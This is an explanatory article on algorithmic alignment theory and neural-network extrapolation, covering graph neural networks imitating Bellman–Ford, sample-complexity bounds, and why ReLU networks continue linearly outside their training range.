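# Algorithmic alignment and when neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

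## Extrapolation, graph neural networks and the Bellman–Ford algorithm

Algorithmic alignment is the theory that a neural network learns a procedure well when its architecture, the fixed plan of how its parts connect, already has the procedure's structure, so that only simple steps remain to be learned. Researchers first used the theory to explain how many training examples a network needs. They later extended it to extrapolation, which is prediction on inputs outside the training range, such as larger numbers or larger maps. A correct program for finding the shortest route works on a map of any size, but neural networks often lose accuracy outside that range. The extended theory is an attempt to describe when they remain accurate.

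Experiments on extrapolation have had mixed results. The simplest neural network, the feedforward network or multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes a fixed-length list of numbers through successive layers. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite two papers from 1992, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, in which such networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials beyond the training data. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) gives a similar account of Barnard and Wessels and traces the study of the problem back to 1990.

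Graph neural networks (GNNs) later did much better on tasks that look harder. A GNN takes in a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and its trainable parts are small MLPs. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained several networks on graphs of 20 nodes to imitate a shortest-path algorithm step by step, then tested them on graphs of 50 and 100 nodes. For each node, the network had to identify the previous node on the shortest path from a source. The best GNN, in which each node took the maximum of its neighbours' messages, was right 97% of the time at 20 nodes and 91% at 100. A variant that averaged the messages instead fell from 94% to 44%. These results leave open why a network made of MLPs can extrapolate further than an MLP alone, and why accuracy depends so much on an operation with no trainable parameters.

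### Training support and extrapolation error

The training support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. If training inputs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the support is that whole interval, and it includes 0.3 even if no training example was 0.3. Handling a new input therefore does not always require extrapolation.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Let g be the true function and f the trained model. Choose a distribution P over inputs outside the training support, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction is from the truth. The extrapolation error is the expected loss under P:

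E over x ~ P of ℓ( f(x), g(x) )

A model extrapolates well if this number is small, but the number depends heavily on P, so a claim that a network "extrapolates" means little unless it specifies the test distribution. Suppose the true function is x², and a model fits it perfectly between −1 and 1 but continues to the right along the tangent line, 2x − 1. (Networks of the kind described below continue in roughly straight lines.) The model predicts 3 instead of 4 at x = 2, which may be tolerable, but 19 instead of 100 at x = 10.

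A graph problem can fall outside the support of the training data in at least four ways. Values such as edge weights can be larger than in training. The graph can have more nodes, and success in that case is called size generalization. The structure can be unfamiliar, as when a network trained on trees is tested on a dense mesh of the same size. The task can also need more steps of computation than the network ran in training. Xu and colleagues say that earlier work had tested GNNs only on larger graphs, and they added tests on unseen structures, edge weights and node features.

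Graph size, path distances and the number of steps are hard to vary separately. Veličković and colleagues drew edge weights from between 0.2 and 1 for graphs of every size, and used the same seven families of graphs in training and testing. But one family was the ladder, two parallel rows of nodes joined by rungs. Crossing a 20-node ladder from corner to opposite corner takes at least 10 edges, and crossing a 100-node ladder takes at least 50. Testing on larger graphs therefore also tested, in part, how the network handled larger distances and more steps.

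### ReLU networks and the NTK regime

Each unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) MLP computes max(0, w·x + b). It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and the last layer is a plain weighted sum. Two units are enough to produce the absolute value of x exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Like the absolute value, every function a ReLU MLP computes is made of straight pieces joined at creases.

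With enough units, such pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Capacity alone is therefore a poor guide to behaviour outside the support, because many settings of the weights fit the same training examples but give different outputs elsewhere. The training method determines which of these settings the network reaches. This is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the training examples. Predicting how a network extrapolates requires knowing which of the many fitting functions gradient descent will reach.

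The effect of training an ordinary network is very hard to work out, because each change to a weight alters the effect of all the others. Theorists often study an idealization called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at random with a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to kernel regression, a much older and simpler method. A kernel is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression scores a new input's similarity to each training example and predicts a weighted sum of those scores, with the weights chosen to fit the training answers.

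The NTK regime is useful because it gives an explicit formula for the network's prediction at every input, including inputs far outside the training support. But no actual network is infinitely wide, and ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn, whereas the measure of similarity in the idealized network stays fixed throughout training. A theorem about the NTK regime is therefore exact for infinitely wide networks, but for real networks it is a prediction that experiments have to check.

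### The graph neural network update

An MLP with inputs for 20 nodes cannot even accept a graph of 100. A GNN gets round this by working node by node. Each node u starts with a vector h₀(u) that holds its features. In round k the network computes a new vector for every node from the vectors of its neighbours. In the form that Xu and colleagues take as standard, the update is:

hₖ(u) = sum over v in N(u) of MLPₖ( hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v,u) )

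Here N(u) is the set of u's neighbours and w(v,u) is the feature on the edge from v to u, such as its length. For each neighbour, a small MLP turns the two nodes' current vectors and the edge feature into a message, and the sum combines the messages. This combining operation is the aggregation. If the task requires an answer for each node, the vectors after the final round K supply it. If it requires one answer for the whole graph, a further operation, the readout, combines all the nodes, and a last MLP processes the result:

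h(G) = MLP( sum over all u in G of the final vector of u )

Each MLP is a module, a trainable part of the network. The designer can replace either sum with a mean, a maximum or a minimum. If a node receives the messages 4 and 3, the sum is 7, the mean is 3.5, the maximum is 4 and the minimum is 3. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result, and a node can have any number of them because the same module processes each one. A GNN can therefore run on a graph of any size, but it won't necessarily give the right answer.

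### Bellman–Ford by hand

Dynamic programming solves a problem by repeatedly updating the answers to its subproblems. At each iteration, the new answer to a subproblem is a function of the previous answers to all of them. Shortest paths suit this method because they break into parts. If the shortest path from s to t goes through u, it consists of the shortest path from s to u and the shortest path from u to t (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*).

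The Bellman–Ford algorithm applies this to find the distance from one source node to every other node. It gives the source the value 0 and all other nodes the value infinity. Then, at each step, every node compares its current value with what it would cost to arrive through each neighbour, and keeps the smallest:

dₖ(u) = min( dₖ₋₁(u), min over v in N(u) of dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v,u) )

An example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, with s as the source. Its directed edges are s→a with weight 4, s→b with weight 1, b→a with weight 2 and a→c with weight 1.

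| Step | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the first step, a and b receive the weights of their direct edges from s. In the second, the distance at a drops from 4 to 1 + 2 = 3, because the path through b is shorter than the direct edge. The distance at c becomes 4 + 1 = 5 in the same step, because it is computed from the old value of a. It drops to 3 + 1 = 4 in the third step, and a fourth step would change nothing. After k steps, each node holds the length of the shortest path from s that uses at most k edges.

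Authors often leave the node's own previous value out of the formula, but the example needs it because no edge leads into s. Without that term, s would lose its 0 after the first step, and b would lose its 1 after the second. Veličković and colleagues keep the term and also give every node an edge to itself. Nerem and colleagues count each node among its own neighbours, with an edge of weight zero, which has the same effect. Networks work with finite numbers, so infinity must also be replaced. Veličković and colleagues use the length of the longest shortest path in the graph plus 1, and Nerem and colleagues use a number greater than the sum of all the edge weights. Both replacements tend to grow with the graph, so they can also leave the training range.

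With each node as its own neighbour, the algorithm and a GNN with min aggregation line up almost symbol for symbol:

dₖ(u) = min over v in N(u) of dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v,u)

hₖ(u) = min over v in N(u) of MLPₖ( hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v,u) )

The node's vector represents the distance, the aggregation takes the minimum, and each round is one step of the algorithm, so the module only has to learn to add two numbers. A single ReLU unit can do that exactly, with weight 0 on the node's own vector and weight 1 on the other two inputs. Distances and edge weights are never negative here, so the unit's cut-off at zero never applies. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* that a single large MLP would have to learn the whole loop over nodes and steps. They generalize this comparison by defining a network as algorithmically aligned with an algorithm if a few modules, each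 with an easy function to learn, are enough to reproduce the algorithm.

The match proves that a correct setting of the weights exists, but not that training will find it. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* warns that GNNs easily overfit to the training distribution and learn "clever hacks" that sidestep the procedure. For shortest paths, one such hack might be counting edges, which would score perfectly in training if the path with the fewest edges were the cheapest in every training graph. On the four-node example, the network would then send the traveller straight from s to a, at a cost of 4 instead of 3.

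The example also illustrates the fourth kind of extrapolation. In a GNN, information travels one edge per round. The weight of edge s–b enters b's vector in the first round, a's in the second and c's in the third. A GNN with only two rounds cannot use that weight to compute its output for c, so no choice of modules could make that output correct for every value of the weight. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, prove a general version: if the neighbourhood that determines a node's correct output grows with the graph, a GNN with a fixed number of rounds lacks the information to stay accurate on large graphs, even after retraining.

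The natural remedy is to use one module for all rounds and run it for more rounds on larger graphs. However, Wang and colleagues caution that accuracy at the training depth does not establish that the learned update is still accurate on the states that arise in a longer run. Small errors also build up. Along a chain of edges of weight 1, a module that inflates every result by 1% overestimates the distance by about 2% after 3 edges and 30% after 50.

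Some tasks don't need more computation on larger graphs. Counting a node's neighbours takes one round in a graph of any size. Wang and colleagues also describe a diffusion process on a ring of nodes in which each step averages the neighbours' values, multiplies the average by a factor α below 1, and mixes the node's original input back in. For random inputs of variance 1, stopping after k steps gives a mean squared error of at most α²ᵏ, however many steps the full process has. With α = ½, the error is below 0.001 after five steps.

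### Why ordinary learning theory gives no guarantee

The standard mathematical account of learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues' 2019 paper uses its best-known form, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A function is learnable from M examples if, with high probability, the trained model's output is within a small error of the truth on an input from the distribution that produced those examples. Inputs outside the support of that distribution have zero probability, so the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs on them.

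No proof can guarantee accuracy outside the training support without further assumptions. Two target functions can agree everywhere on the training support and differ by 10 at some point outside it. They generate identical training data, so a given training procedure returns the same model for both, and at that point the model must be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed in general, since the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the sampled domain. They make the problem tractable by considering only functions with an explicit expression and preferring those that satisfy simpler differential equations.

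Differences in graph size are an especially severe case of distribution shift. Nerem and colleagues observe that when the test graphs are all larger than the training graphs, the two distributions share no inputs, so the current statistical theory of generalization does not apply. They make an exception for restrictive assumptions about where the graphs come from, such as that small and large graphs are samples from one underlying random model (a graphon). Without such assumptions, a guarantee has to rely on something besides the training data: the form of the target function, the architecture, or the bias of gradient descent. The original theory of algorithmic alignment uses the architecture, but it measures success in the PAC sense, so its guarantee is also limited to the support of the training distribution.

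## Algorithmic alignment as a theory of how many examples a network needs

In experiments before 2019, GNNs did well on tasks about relations between objects, and less structured networks often failed. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues showed that the less structured networks could also express the right answer in the setting they studied, so a lack of expressive power did not explain the failures there. In that setting, the input is a set of objects, each with a feature vector, and the GNN has an edge between every pair of objects.

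They compared three architectures. The MLP receives all the vectors as one long list, and the GNN passes messages between all pairs. Deep Sets, which is simpler than a GNN, processes each object on its own and adds up the results:

y = MLP₂( sum over all objects s of MLP₁( xₛ ) )

Deep Sets can approximate any continuous function of a set arbitrarily closely, provided that the order of the objects does not matter and their number and features are bounded. A GNN can do the same, because its message module can ignore one of the two objects and so behave like Deep Sets. An MLP can reproduce any GNN, since it can hold a separate copy of the message module for every pair of objects and every round. All three can therefore represent the right answer, and Xu and colleagues tuned each one until it fitted its training examples perfectly. Any difference in test accuracy must come from how well the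 networks generalize.

The argument relies on every pair of nodes being joined by an edge. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, notes that on ordinary graphs, a GNN whose nodes have no distinguishing labels cannot determine the graph's diameter or count its cycles. More training data would not help with such tasks.

### The definition of algorithmic alignment

The sample complexity of a function g is the smallest number of training examples a given method needs to learn it in the PAC sense. Xu and colleagues write it as C(g, ε, δ), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. The method includes both the network and the training procedure, so the same function can require few examples with one architecture and many with another.

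Algorithmic alignment applies this measure to the parts of a network. Suppose the network has n modules, and that it would compute the target g exactly if the functions f₁, …, fₙ took the modules' places. The network then aligns with g at level M if

n × ( the largest of the C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ) ≤ M

A smaller M means better alignment. If a network has two modules, and the functions they must learn need 1,000 and 5,000 examples, M is 2 × 5,000 = 10,000. A plain MLP also fits the definition, with one module that must learn all of g. Splitting g among several modules therefore lowers M only when the hardest part is much easier to learn than the whole.

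The factor n gives designers a reason to reuse modules. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, points out that a GNN with different weights in each round would have to learn the same Bellman–Ford update separately for each one. If learning that update takes 1,000 examples, sharing one module across seven rounds reduces M from 7,000 to 1,000.

### Why loops are expensive for an MLP

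To estimate what a single module needs, Xu and colleagues extend a theorem that Arora and colleagues proved in 2019 about gradient descent on very wide two-layer MLPs. It covers functions that are sums of powers:

g(x) = sum over j of αⱼ (βⱼ · x)^pⱼ

Each exponent pⱼ is either 1 or an even number. For a function with one output, the sample complexity is at most a constant times

( sum over j of pⱼ |αⱼ| ‖βⱼ‖^pⱼ + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

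where ‖βⱼ‖ is the length of the vector βⱼ. The sum over j works like a price for the function. Adding a distance and an edge weight has β = (1, 1) and exponent 1, so its price is √2, or about 1.4. The squared difference (x − y)² has β = (1, −1) and exponent 2, so its price is 2 × 2 = 4. Steep functions cost far more: the price of (2x)¹⁰ is 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240.

An MLP needs many examples to learn a loop because it cannot reuse a calculation. A program can apply one line of code to a thousand pairs of objects, but an MLP has to learn the calculation separately for each pair, in different weights, and each copy adds to the number of examples it needs. In a GNN, the loop over pairs is part of the architecture, so the module needs only enough examples to learn the calculation once.

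### From the modules to the whole network

Low sample complexity for each module does not immediately give low sample complexity for the network, because each module works on the imperfect outputs of the one before. The main theorem of the 2019 paper closes this gap under three assumptions. If a network aligns with g at level M, then M examples are enough to learn g with error O(ε) and failure probability O(δ), provided that:

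- **Sequential training.** The modules learn one after another, and each has the correct intermediate answers as its labels. For Bellman–Ford, the training data would have to include every node's distance after every step.
- **Stability.** A small shift in a module's training inputs changes the learned function by at most L₀ times the largest shift.
- **Lipschitz modules.** A learned module magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor L₁.

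The proof bounds the error one module at a time. Suppose a module's inputs are off by e. Its output is then off by at most L₁e because it is processing a wrong input, plus L₀e because it trained on wrong inputs, plus its own learning error ε, for a total of at most (L₀ + L₁)e + ε. Over a fixed number of modules, the error stays within a fixed multiple of ε, which is enough to prove the theorem.

That multiple can be large, however. If L₀ and L₁ are both 1, the bound on the error is 3ε after two modules, 7ε after three and 1,023ε after ten, not counting the errors that add up when a node sums its messages. Jegelka, a co-author of the 2019 paper, lists the Lipschitz constants, the number of modules and the graph size among the factors hidden in the big-O notation. The guarantee is therefore much more informative for a network with two or three modules than for one that imitates a long computation.

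A corollary compares a GNN with an MLP on one simple function. Take ℓ objects with one number each, and let the target be the sum of all squared differences:

g = sum over all i and j of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

A GNN with one round only has to learn (x − y)², which has a complexity of 4, because its architecture does the adding. The MLP has to learn the whole sum, which has ℓ(ℓ − 1) nonzero terms, each with a complexity of 4. With 25 objects, the MLP's total is 2,400. Errors on individual pairs add up in the same way for both networks, so they cancel out of the comparison. The MLP's bound on the number of examples is therefore O(ℓ²) times the GNN's.

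### Experiments on four kinds of task

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks with increasingly complex structure. For each task, they identified the architecture that matches an algorithm for solving it, and predicted that this architecture would generalize and simpler ones would not.

In the first two tasks, the input is a set of 25 treasures, each with a location, a value and one of six colours. One task is to find the difference between the highest and lowest values, and the other is to name the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. The third task is a game in which a trainer must defeat a particular monster with as little effort as possible, and can fight weaker monsters on the way. Each move takes effort equal to the distance travelled times the difference in level. This is a shortest-path problem in which the network also has to learn the edge weights. The fourth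 task, subset sum, is to decide whether some of six whole numbers add up to zero.

| Task | Training examples | Aligned network | Less aligned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in value | 50,000 | Deep Sets: 96% | MLP: 9% |
| Furthest pair | 60,000 | GNN: over 90% | Deep Sets: 21% |
| Monster trainer | 200,000 | GNN with 7 rounds: 95% | Deep Sets and GNNs with under 4 rounds: clearly lower |
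| Subset sum | 40,000 | Neural Exhaustive Search: 98% | GNN, Deep Sets and MLP: much lower |

Lack of capacity does not explain the failures. For the treasure tasks, the hyperparameter search allowed MLPs and Deep Sets to have up to 16 layers and 5,000 units per layer, while GNN modules could have at most four layers and 256 units per layer.

The most direct evidence for the theory comes from a change to the first task. When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value before passing them to the MLP, its accuracy rose from 9% to 100%. On a sorted list, the answer is the last value minus the first, a single subtraction that the network can learn from very few examples. The architecture and the question stayed the same, and only the computation the network had to learn changed.

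In the monster game, when the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 games, the accuracy of a GNN with four rounds rose by 23%, and that of Deep Sets by 0.2%. The other comparisons give weaker support for a theory about how many examples a network needs, because each shows accuracy at only one training size.

Xu and colleagues designed Neural Exhaustive Search, an architecture for subset sum that copies a brute-force algorithm. It lists all 63 non-empty subsets of the six numbers, passes each one through the same small network, and takes the maximum of the results. The trained part only has to recognize whether one subset sums to zero. Computing time grows quickly with the length of the list, since 20 numbers have more than a million subsets.

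Xu and colleagues attribute the GNN's failure on subset sum to the problem being NP-hard, which they take to rule out dynamic programming. This is too strong, because subset sum has a textbook dynamic program that keeps a table of all the totals reachable so far and updates it one number at a time. With six numbers between −200 and 200, the table needs at most 2,401 entries. A better explanation is that the GNN's nodes were the six numbers, whereas the algorithm's subproblems are the possible totals.

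### Gaps between the theorem and the experiments

The theorem assumes intermediate labels, so it does not cover these experiments. Xu and colleagues trained all the modules together on final answers alone, as is usual in practice, and left the theory of that case to future work. They still observed the same pattern, and Jegelka reports that better alignment has also helped in other experiments with this kind of training.

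The comparison between the MLP and the GNN is also limited because both figures are upper bounds on how many examples each network needs. A better proof might show that an MLP can learn the sum of squared differences from far fewer examples than the corollary's bound. Jegelka therefore describes the result as a gap in upper bounds. The theorem doesn't prove that the networks need different numbers of examples, though the experiments suggest that such differences exist.

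Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, prove a different kind of gap, between GNNs and decision trees, which answer a question by checking one input after another. The task is to decide whether a path of at most two edges connects two given nodes. A GNN needs only a simple rule, by which a node switches on if any of its neighbours is on. A decision tree that checks individual edges needs at least 1.5ⁿ⁻² leaves for a graph of n nodes, or about 280 million for 50 nodes. This limits what a small decision tree can represent. An MLP doesn't have the same limit, so the proof doesn't show how many examples an MLP needs.

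Le and Weber's main result is about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large trained one. They show that an aligned GNN can learn this way if simple pieces of the algorithm can be computed as weighted sums of the large model's internal activations. Their method is efficient only when the number of nodes is fixed, the number of rounds is constant and the update rule is simple. They also cite work showing that learning GNNs is computationally hard in the worst case, so finding the right function may take too long even with enough examples.

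Another difficulty is that more than one algorithm can solve a task. Xu and colleagues compare finding the best alignment to computing Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general procedure can compute. They add that any alignment with an acceptable M is good enough. That is true for explaining success, but predicting failure would require showing that no good alignment exists.

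The sum of squared differences illustrates the problem. It looks like a task about pairs, which would favour a GNN over Deep Sets. But it also equals

2ℓ × (sum of the xᵢ²) − 2 × (sum of the xᵢ)²

For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, both formulas give 28. Deep Sets can compute the second one easily. The first module outputs x and x² for each number, the architecture adds them up, and the second module combines the two totals. To explain why Deep Sets fail on relations between pairs, Xu and colleagues prove that a function which is zero only when x = y cannot be written as f(x) + f(y). That proof covers the addition but not the module after it, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut like this one. The 21% accuracy on the furthest-pair task is the evidence that Deep Sets can't easily learn such a shortcut there.

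The same freedom appears when explaining a success in the monster game. Bellman–Ford needs seven steps for the game's longest routes, yet a GNN with four rounds scored 94%, almost as high as one with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a different algorithm, which searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Four rounds are enough for that. The explanation is plausible, but they did not check whether the trained network works this way.

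### Graph neural networks as dynamic programmers

The definition of alignment does not specify what it means for an architecture and an algorithm to have the same structure. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) observe that the 2019 paper supported its general claim about GNNs and dynamic programming with one worked analogy, Bellman–Ford, and report finding no concrete follow-up in the literature. They set out to describe GNNs and dynamic programming in a single mathematical form.

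They start from the idea that a dynamic program also runs on a graph. Each subproblem is a node, and an edge joins two subproblems if one needs the other's answer. In Bellman–Ford, this graph is the original map, but other algorithms, such as the one for subset sum, can use a different graph.

The obstacle is that neural networks and dynamic programs use different arithmetic. A neural network multiplies and adds real numbers, whereas Bellman–Ford adds numbers and takes minimums. The two systems obey similar laws. For example, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c, and a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). A system with two such operations is called a semiring. Dudzik and Veličković write their common form for an arbitrary semiring, which covers both cases.

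The form, which they call an integral transform, has three steps:

1. Copy the input data to every place that needs it.
2. Combine the copies at each place into one message.
3. Combine all the messages that go to the same destination.

Bellman–Ford combines the copies by addition and the messages by taking the minimum, while a GNN uses an MLP for the first step and the aggregation for the second. Checking alignment then means comparing two diagrams that show which data go where.

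This led to a new design for algorithms that compute an answer for each pair of nodes. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, for example, finds the shortest distance between every pair by trying each other node as a stopover, so it needs a message for every group of three nodes, while an ordinary GNN only has messages for pairs. Dudzik and Veličković added messages for triples and tested the result on CLRS, a benchmark of classical algorithms, using inputs from outside the training distribution. On 27 tasks, average accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.1% for algorithms that work on edges, and from 35.4% to 36.3% for the others.

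The larger gain appeared where the analysis predicted it, but the absolute scores show that a matching diagram leaves much unexplained. In a smaller experiment on six algorithms, triples raised accuracy on Floyd–Warshall itself only from 7.5% to 9.0%. The diagrams describe how data flow through a network but, unlike the 2019 theory, include no measure of how hard each module's function is to learn.

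### A guarantee inside the training distribution only

The 2019 theory measures that difficulty in the PAC sense, so it covers only inputs from the training distribution. In all four experiments, the test sets had the same number of objects and range of values as the training sets.

This affects which functions count as easy. The GNNs in the 2019 experiments aggregated by summing, so they had no built-in minimum. Xu and colleagues point out that a network can get round this with a smooth approximation:

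min(a, b) ≈ −(1/t) log( e^(−ta) + e^(−tb) )

For the values 4 and 3, this gives 2.69 with t = 1 and almost exactly 3 with t = 10. One module has to learn the exponential and a later one the logarithm. Both functions are curved, but an MLP can fit them closely over a limited range, so a GNN that sums can still count as aligned with Bellman–Ford. The later, stricter version of alignment excludes this solution because it allows the modules to learn only linear functions.

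On a map with longer distances, the modules receive inputs larger than any they trained on. An MLP that has learned the exponential between 0 and 10 could output any value at 50 without contradicting the theorem. Whether the whole network still gives the right distances depends on what each MLP outputs beyond its training range.

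## Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside their training data

A ReLU MLP with a single input becomes a straight line far enough from its training data because of its architecture. In a network with one hidden layer, unit i computes max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ), which has one kink, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. To the right of its kink, the unit is a rising straight line if wᵢ is positive and zero if wᵢ is negative. To the right of all the kinks, the network is a sum of straight lines, so it is a straight line too. Its slope there is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ, where aᵢ is the unit's weight in the output layer. A deeper network can have many more kinks, but the number is finite, so it also becomes a straight line past the last one.

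For the idealized network that fits x² between −1 and 1 and then follows the tangent, the error to the right of that range is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which is 4 at x = 3 and keeps growing. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a real network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. The network fitted that range almost exactly and, to the right of it, roughly followed the line 6x − 9, the tangent at x = 3.

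More data from the same range would not change this, because gradient descent would still receive no errors from outside the range to correct the slope there. In another of their experiments, a network with 12 hidden units learned x² from evenly spaced points. Going from 5 points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the kinks better.

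### Why a finite number of pieces is not enough

The architecture of a finite ReLU network guarantees that its output eventually becomes a straight line, but doesn't determine where that line begins. For example, adding the unit 1,000 × max(0, x − 50) to any network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 doesn't change its outputs on the training data or its loss, but makes its output turn sharply upwards at x = 50. An infinitely wide network may have no last kink. Explaining why real networks straighten out close to the training data therefore requires knowing which kinks gradient descent produces.

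*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways in which a wide network with one input can learn. In the kernel regime, the network fits a smooth curve with as little bending as possible. In the adaptive regime, where the units move during training, it fits straight segments joined at kinks that cluster at the training points.

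*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) identifies the smooth curve for certain initializations as the natural cubic spline, the curve through the training points that minimizes the integral of the squared second derivative. The spline is straight beyond the last training point because bending there would increase the integral without improving the fit. Its slope there is close to the target's only if the data are dense. For x² with training points at −1, 0 and 1, the spline leaves the range with slope 1.5. As more points fill the interval, this approaches 2, the slope of x² at x = 1.

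### Theorem 1: a straight line along every ray

In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues prove a result for any number of inputs. Choose a direction v, a vector of length 1, and move outwards from the origin along the points tv. Suppose that a two-layer ReLU MLP (one hidden layer and an output layer) trains with squared loss in the NTK regime. Then for every direction v there is a constant βᵥ such that, for any step h > 0,

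( f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ) / h → βᵥ as t → ∞

The slope approaches βᵥ at a rate of O(1/t). Both βᵥ and the constants in the rate depend on the training data and on the direction.

The proof works with the features of the kernel:

1. In the NTK regime, the trained network is a weighted sum of fixed features. Among all the weightings that fit the training data, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.
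2. For a two-layer ReLU network, every feature has an on–off switch. Append a constant 1 to the input to represent the biases, and call the result x̂. Each random vector w then supplies two kinds of feature, x̂ itself and w·x̂, which count only if w·x̂ is at least 0.
3. Training fixes the weights. Along a ray, each feature is a straight line in t until its switch flips, so only flips can bend the prediction.
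4. The switch for w depends on the sign of w·(tv, 1), which is also the sign of w·(v, 1/t). As t grows, 1/t vanishes, and the switches settle into the pattern given by w·(v, 0).
5. The share of switches not yet in their final position is proportional to the angle between (v, 1/t) and (v, 0), which is arctan(1/t). It is about 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100.

A late flip affects a large feature because the input has grown, but Xu and colleagues show that flips become rare fast enough to compensate. The share that flips between t and t + h is of order h/(t(t + h)), and the effect on the slope grows only like t/h. Their product is of order 1/(t + h), which goes to zero.

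A small case can be worked out exactly. Up to a constant factor, the kernel for this network is

K(x, x′) = 2 (x̂·x̂′)(π − θ) + |x̂| |x̂′| sin θ

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Take one input and two training examples, with output 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. For x ≥ 1, kernel regression gives

f(x) = ( 4x(π − arctan x) + π − 2 ) / (4π − 2)

The prediction's slope is 0.70 just past x = 1, 0.62 at x = 2 and 0.595 at x = 10, and it hardly changes after that. The prediction is nearly straight soon after the last training point, but its slope is well below 1, the slope of the simplest target that fits the data, y = x.

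The theorem depends on where the origin is. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers the reverse case, where all the training inputs are extremely far from the origin and the test input is near it. The prediction then keeps a quadratic term, so it curves. Adding the same large number to every input can therefore change how a network extrapolates, even though the task is essentially the same.

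### Linear along rays, but not linear overall

The slope βᵥ can differ in every direction, so a function can satisfy Theorem 1 without being linear. With one input, there are two rays from the origin, and |x| is linear along each. With two inputs, the L1 norm |x₁| + |x₂| equals t(|v₁| + |v₂|) along the ray in direction v, which is linear in t. But the norm also has creases along both axes, which continue however far they are from the training data. Along the line x₂ = 1,000, for example, it still bends at x₁ = 0.

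Theorem 1 therefore implies that a network can match a target far outside its training range only if the target is almost linear along rays from the origin. Xu and colleagues tested this on functions of 1, 2 or 8 inputs. In the experiments on nonlinear targets, the training inputs came from a cube or sphere that extended 0.5 or 1 from the origin, and the test inputs extended up to 10. The networks had two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, and the researchers measured their average percentage error.

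| Target | Along a ray from the origin | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, xᵀAx | Grows like t² | Poor |
| Sum of cos(2πxᵢ) | Oscillates | Poor |
| Sum of √xᵢ | Grows like √t | Poor |
| L1 norm, sum of \|xᵢ\| | Linear | Good with suitable hyperparameters |
| Linear | Linear | Good across many hyperparameters |

The L1 norm is the most informative case because a ReLU network can represent it exactly and the training data included its kinks, yet some hyperparameters still led to a network that failed to extrapolate it, even with a single input. This counts against a strong claim by Rocha and colleagues, who argue that what a network can represent determines whether it extrapolates. They also require the data to include every kink of the target. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not continue the pattern after training on three of them.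 The L1 results suggest that meeting both conditions is not sufficient and that the details of training matter too.

A straight continuation is also no evidence that the target function is straight. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial between −π and π. The two differ by less than 0.01 on that interval, but by about 12 at x = 2π. A ReLU network trained on either function over that interval would get almost the same data and continue in almost the same way, and its predictions would eventually be wrong in both cases.

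### Lemma 1: 2d examples can be enough

Xu and colleagues also prove positive results for linear targets. Let the target be g(x) = β·x with d inputs. By Lemma 1, if the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites (2d examples), a two-layer ReLU MLP trained on it in the NTK regime learns g exactly everywhere in the input space.

Their proof solves the minimization problem from step 1 above directly, but symmetry offers a shorter route. A ReLU unit is the sum of a linear part and an even part, one that is the same at z and −z:

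max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

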